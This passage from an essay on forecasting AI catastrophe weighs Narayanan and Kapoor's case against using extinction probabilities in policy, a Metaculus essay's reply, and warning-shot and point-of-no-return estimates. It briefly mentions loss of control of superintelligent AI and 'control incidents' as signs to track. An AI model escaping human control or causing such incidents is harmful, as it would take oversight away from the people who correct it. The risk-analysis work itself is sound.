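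Probabilities are much easier to tell apart when the events are more frequent. Telling 30% from 10% with the same strength of evidence takes about 20 questions. Forecasters who disagree about AI disasters could instead forecast billion-dollar cyberattacks or the number of control incidents in the next quarter, and some of them would soon turn out to be wrong.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

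Narayanan and Kapoor oppose using extinction probabilities in policy. They argue that in a liberal democracy, a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people could not reject. A forecaster whose estimate supports the restriction must therefore be able to defend that estimate to a sceptic, and Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to do so.

An inductive estimate is based on past cases. Car insurers can make these estimates well, because choosing a different set of past drivers may change the result by only about 20%. For human extinction, people have proposed comparisons with extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, none of which involved losing control of a superintelligent machine. A deductive estimate needs a trusted model. Astronomers have one for asteroids, since they have observed thousands of small impacts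 and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. AI risk depends on technology and politics, for which no such model exists.

That leaves subjective judgement, which a forecaster can support only with a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at predicting elections may not extend to predicting extinction, and that the judgements vary far too much. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it too low to distinguish from zero on the chart. Narayanan and Kapoor reissued their essay in October 2026 with a new preface, in which they maintain that the latest estimates are no more rigorous than the earlier ones.

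Their argument is much weaker against forecasts of a harm event. Annual malfunction rates from other technologies differ about eightfold, while estimates of the probability of extinction differ more than a hundredfold. Engineers can also check parts of a fault tree, for example by measuring how often pharmacists catch a wrong dose. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, objects that a trend in deaths caused by AI so far would only describe current technology. This objection is serious for forecasts for 2100 but less so for forecasts for the next two or three years. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones because such events recur and forecasters can build a record on them, provided that the wording is clear.

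The argument applies fully to forecasts of the point of no return. That date has no reference class, no accepted model and no way to score a forecast, yet moving its median from two years to 20 raised the chance of a timely warning shot from 7% to 51%. Even with an excellent forecast of warning shots, a government would still need a probability of extinction to choose between waiting and acting, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider that number baseless. In the earlier example with invented costs, lowering the assumed probability of catastrophe from 10% to 1% changed the choice from acting to waiting.

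*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, an essay by a product manager at Metaculus, replies that people who refuse to give numbers still rely on them. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is itself a claim about probability. The essay asks how large the increase would be. Words such as "negligible" also mean different things to different people. The essay cites Metaculus forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine as a more successful example. They rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while newspapers published contradictory accounts, and Russia invaded on 24 February. But that question had a deadline about a year away and resembled many earlier questions, so Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the example without changing their view of extinction forecasts.

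The essay also gives the example of a sceptic who puts extinction at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that cuts off America's power for a day. After such an attack, the sceptic's estimate would rise to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. The mistake supports the essay's case in one respect, since nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only called the risk "negligible". It also shows how easily people invent small probabilities that contradict each other.

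Decisions may not need a precise probability. A commenter on Marcus's newsletter proposes working out how high the risk would have to be to justify each policy. If a licensing law is justified at any risk above 0.5%, people who put the risk at 2% and 20% can both support it without resolving their disagreement, though someone who puts it at 0.01% would still object. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he wonders whether people whose risk estimates differ tenfold would often agree about policies such as legal liability for AI developers.

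Harford doubts that even an accurate number would help much. He retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never asked whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Even a perfect forecast could therefore have misled the company. Similarly, a parliament that knew the chance of a timely warning shot was 15% still wouldn't know whether to draft rules for hospital software or for models that anyone can download.

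The Metaculus essay partly agrees. It argues that identifying the events that would come before a catastrophe is more useful to policymakers than the exact distribution of p(doom). For a warning shot, early signs include the number of control incidents and how much hospitals and power companies let AI agents do without a person's approval. Regulators could start tracking both before anyone agrees on the probability.
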